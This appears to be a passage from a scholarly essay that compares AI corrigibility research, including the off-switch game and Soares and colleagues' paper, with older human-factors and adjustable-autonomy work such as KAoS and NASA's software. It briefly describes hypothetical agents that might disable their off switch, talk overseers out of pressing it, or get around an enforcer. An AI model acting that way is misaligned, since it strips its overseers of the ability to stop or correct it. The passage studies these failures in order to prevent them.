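This is correct about a complete design document, but people also use these terms in requirements, contracts and guidelines before anyone has filled in the details. A hospital that orders a system with "adjustable autonomy" could receive one that its staff can stop at any time, or one that decides for itself when to involve them, and either supplier could cite respectable papers to support its use of the term. The two systems would behave differently when a nurse tells them to stop, so there is a real disagreement about who has authority, even if the choice of name doesn't matter.

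The term "corrigible" also has several definitions, which differ on whom the agent obeys, whether they concern intentions or behaviour, and whether the agent may bring about its own shutdown. A buyer who asked for a corrigible system would still need to specify who can stop it and who can change the list of people with that power.

### Whether older work already covered corrigibility

Human factors researchers could reasonably complain that the question is old. Billings and Woods defended the operator's authority over automation long before 2015, and NASA's engineers let people take over their software one layer at a time. The four conditions have precedents, though these are stronger for some conditions than for others.

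| Condition | Closest older work | What the older work did not require |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown and changes | Manual control in NASA's software; KAoS policies | An agent with no incentive to resist |
| Do not manipulate or deceive | Principles of human-centred automation | An agent that could influence its overseer but does not |
| Repair or report broken safety measures | KAoS, meant to keep working when parts of it failed | Help from the agent itself |
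| Preserve control over new subsystems | KAoS policies that cover whole groups of agents | An agent that builds its own successors and keeps them correctable |

The older researchers had little reason to study an agent's incentives to resist. Friday's model of the world included meetings, locations and replies, but not the form on which users wrote their constraints. Friday therefore could not plan to keep a user away from the form, which in effect made it corrigible. Soares and colleagues make a similar point about simple agents, which programmers can easily make shut down at the press of a button. The difficulties begin when an agent can consider disabling the button or talking people out of pressing it.

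KAoS is the closest precedent because its designers planned for malicious agents. But they relied on an enforcer to block actions, which Soares and colleagues considered insufficient for agents more intelligent than their own designers. Building a capable agent that doesn't want to get around the enforcer is a new aim, and the older work on changeable autonomy doesn't supply a method for it.

The overlap is greater for the off-switch game. Its rule for when to defer is a special case of the one Scerri and colleagues published 14 years earlier, with no waiting and no option to take the decision back. Its new contribution is to explain that a robot would leave its off switch working because it treats the human's choice as evidence about its own goal.

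Neither founding paper cites this earlier research. *Corrigibility* has eight references, including works on decision theory, the dangers of advanced AI and unexpected solutions found by evolutionary algorithms. *The Off-Switch Game* draws on economics, including work on how employers give employees the right incentives, and on a model of a digital assistant that infers its user's goal, but it cites nothing on adjustable autonomy or human factors. The missing citations help explain why the later authors rederived part of the older work, though they don't prove that the later authors repeated it.

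They also left out evidence that corrigibility needs. Carey and Everitt's proof assumes a vigilant human, and the off-switch game needs an estimate of how often people err. Human factors researchers have studied both vigilance and human error for decades. In Inagaki's example, a driver trusts the cruise control and relaxes while it follows the wrong car. The brake pedal works, but the driver doesn't press it. An agent that yields to every request would be no safer with that driver in charge unless its designers also gave the driver a reason to pay attention.
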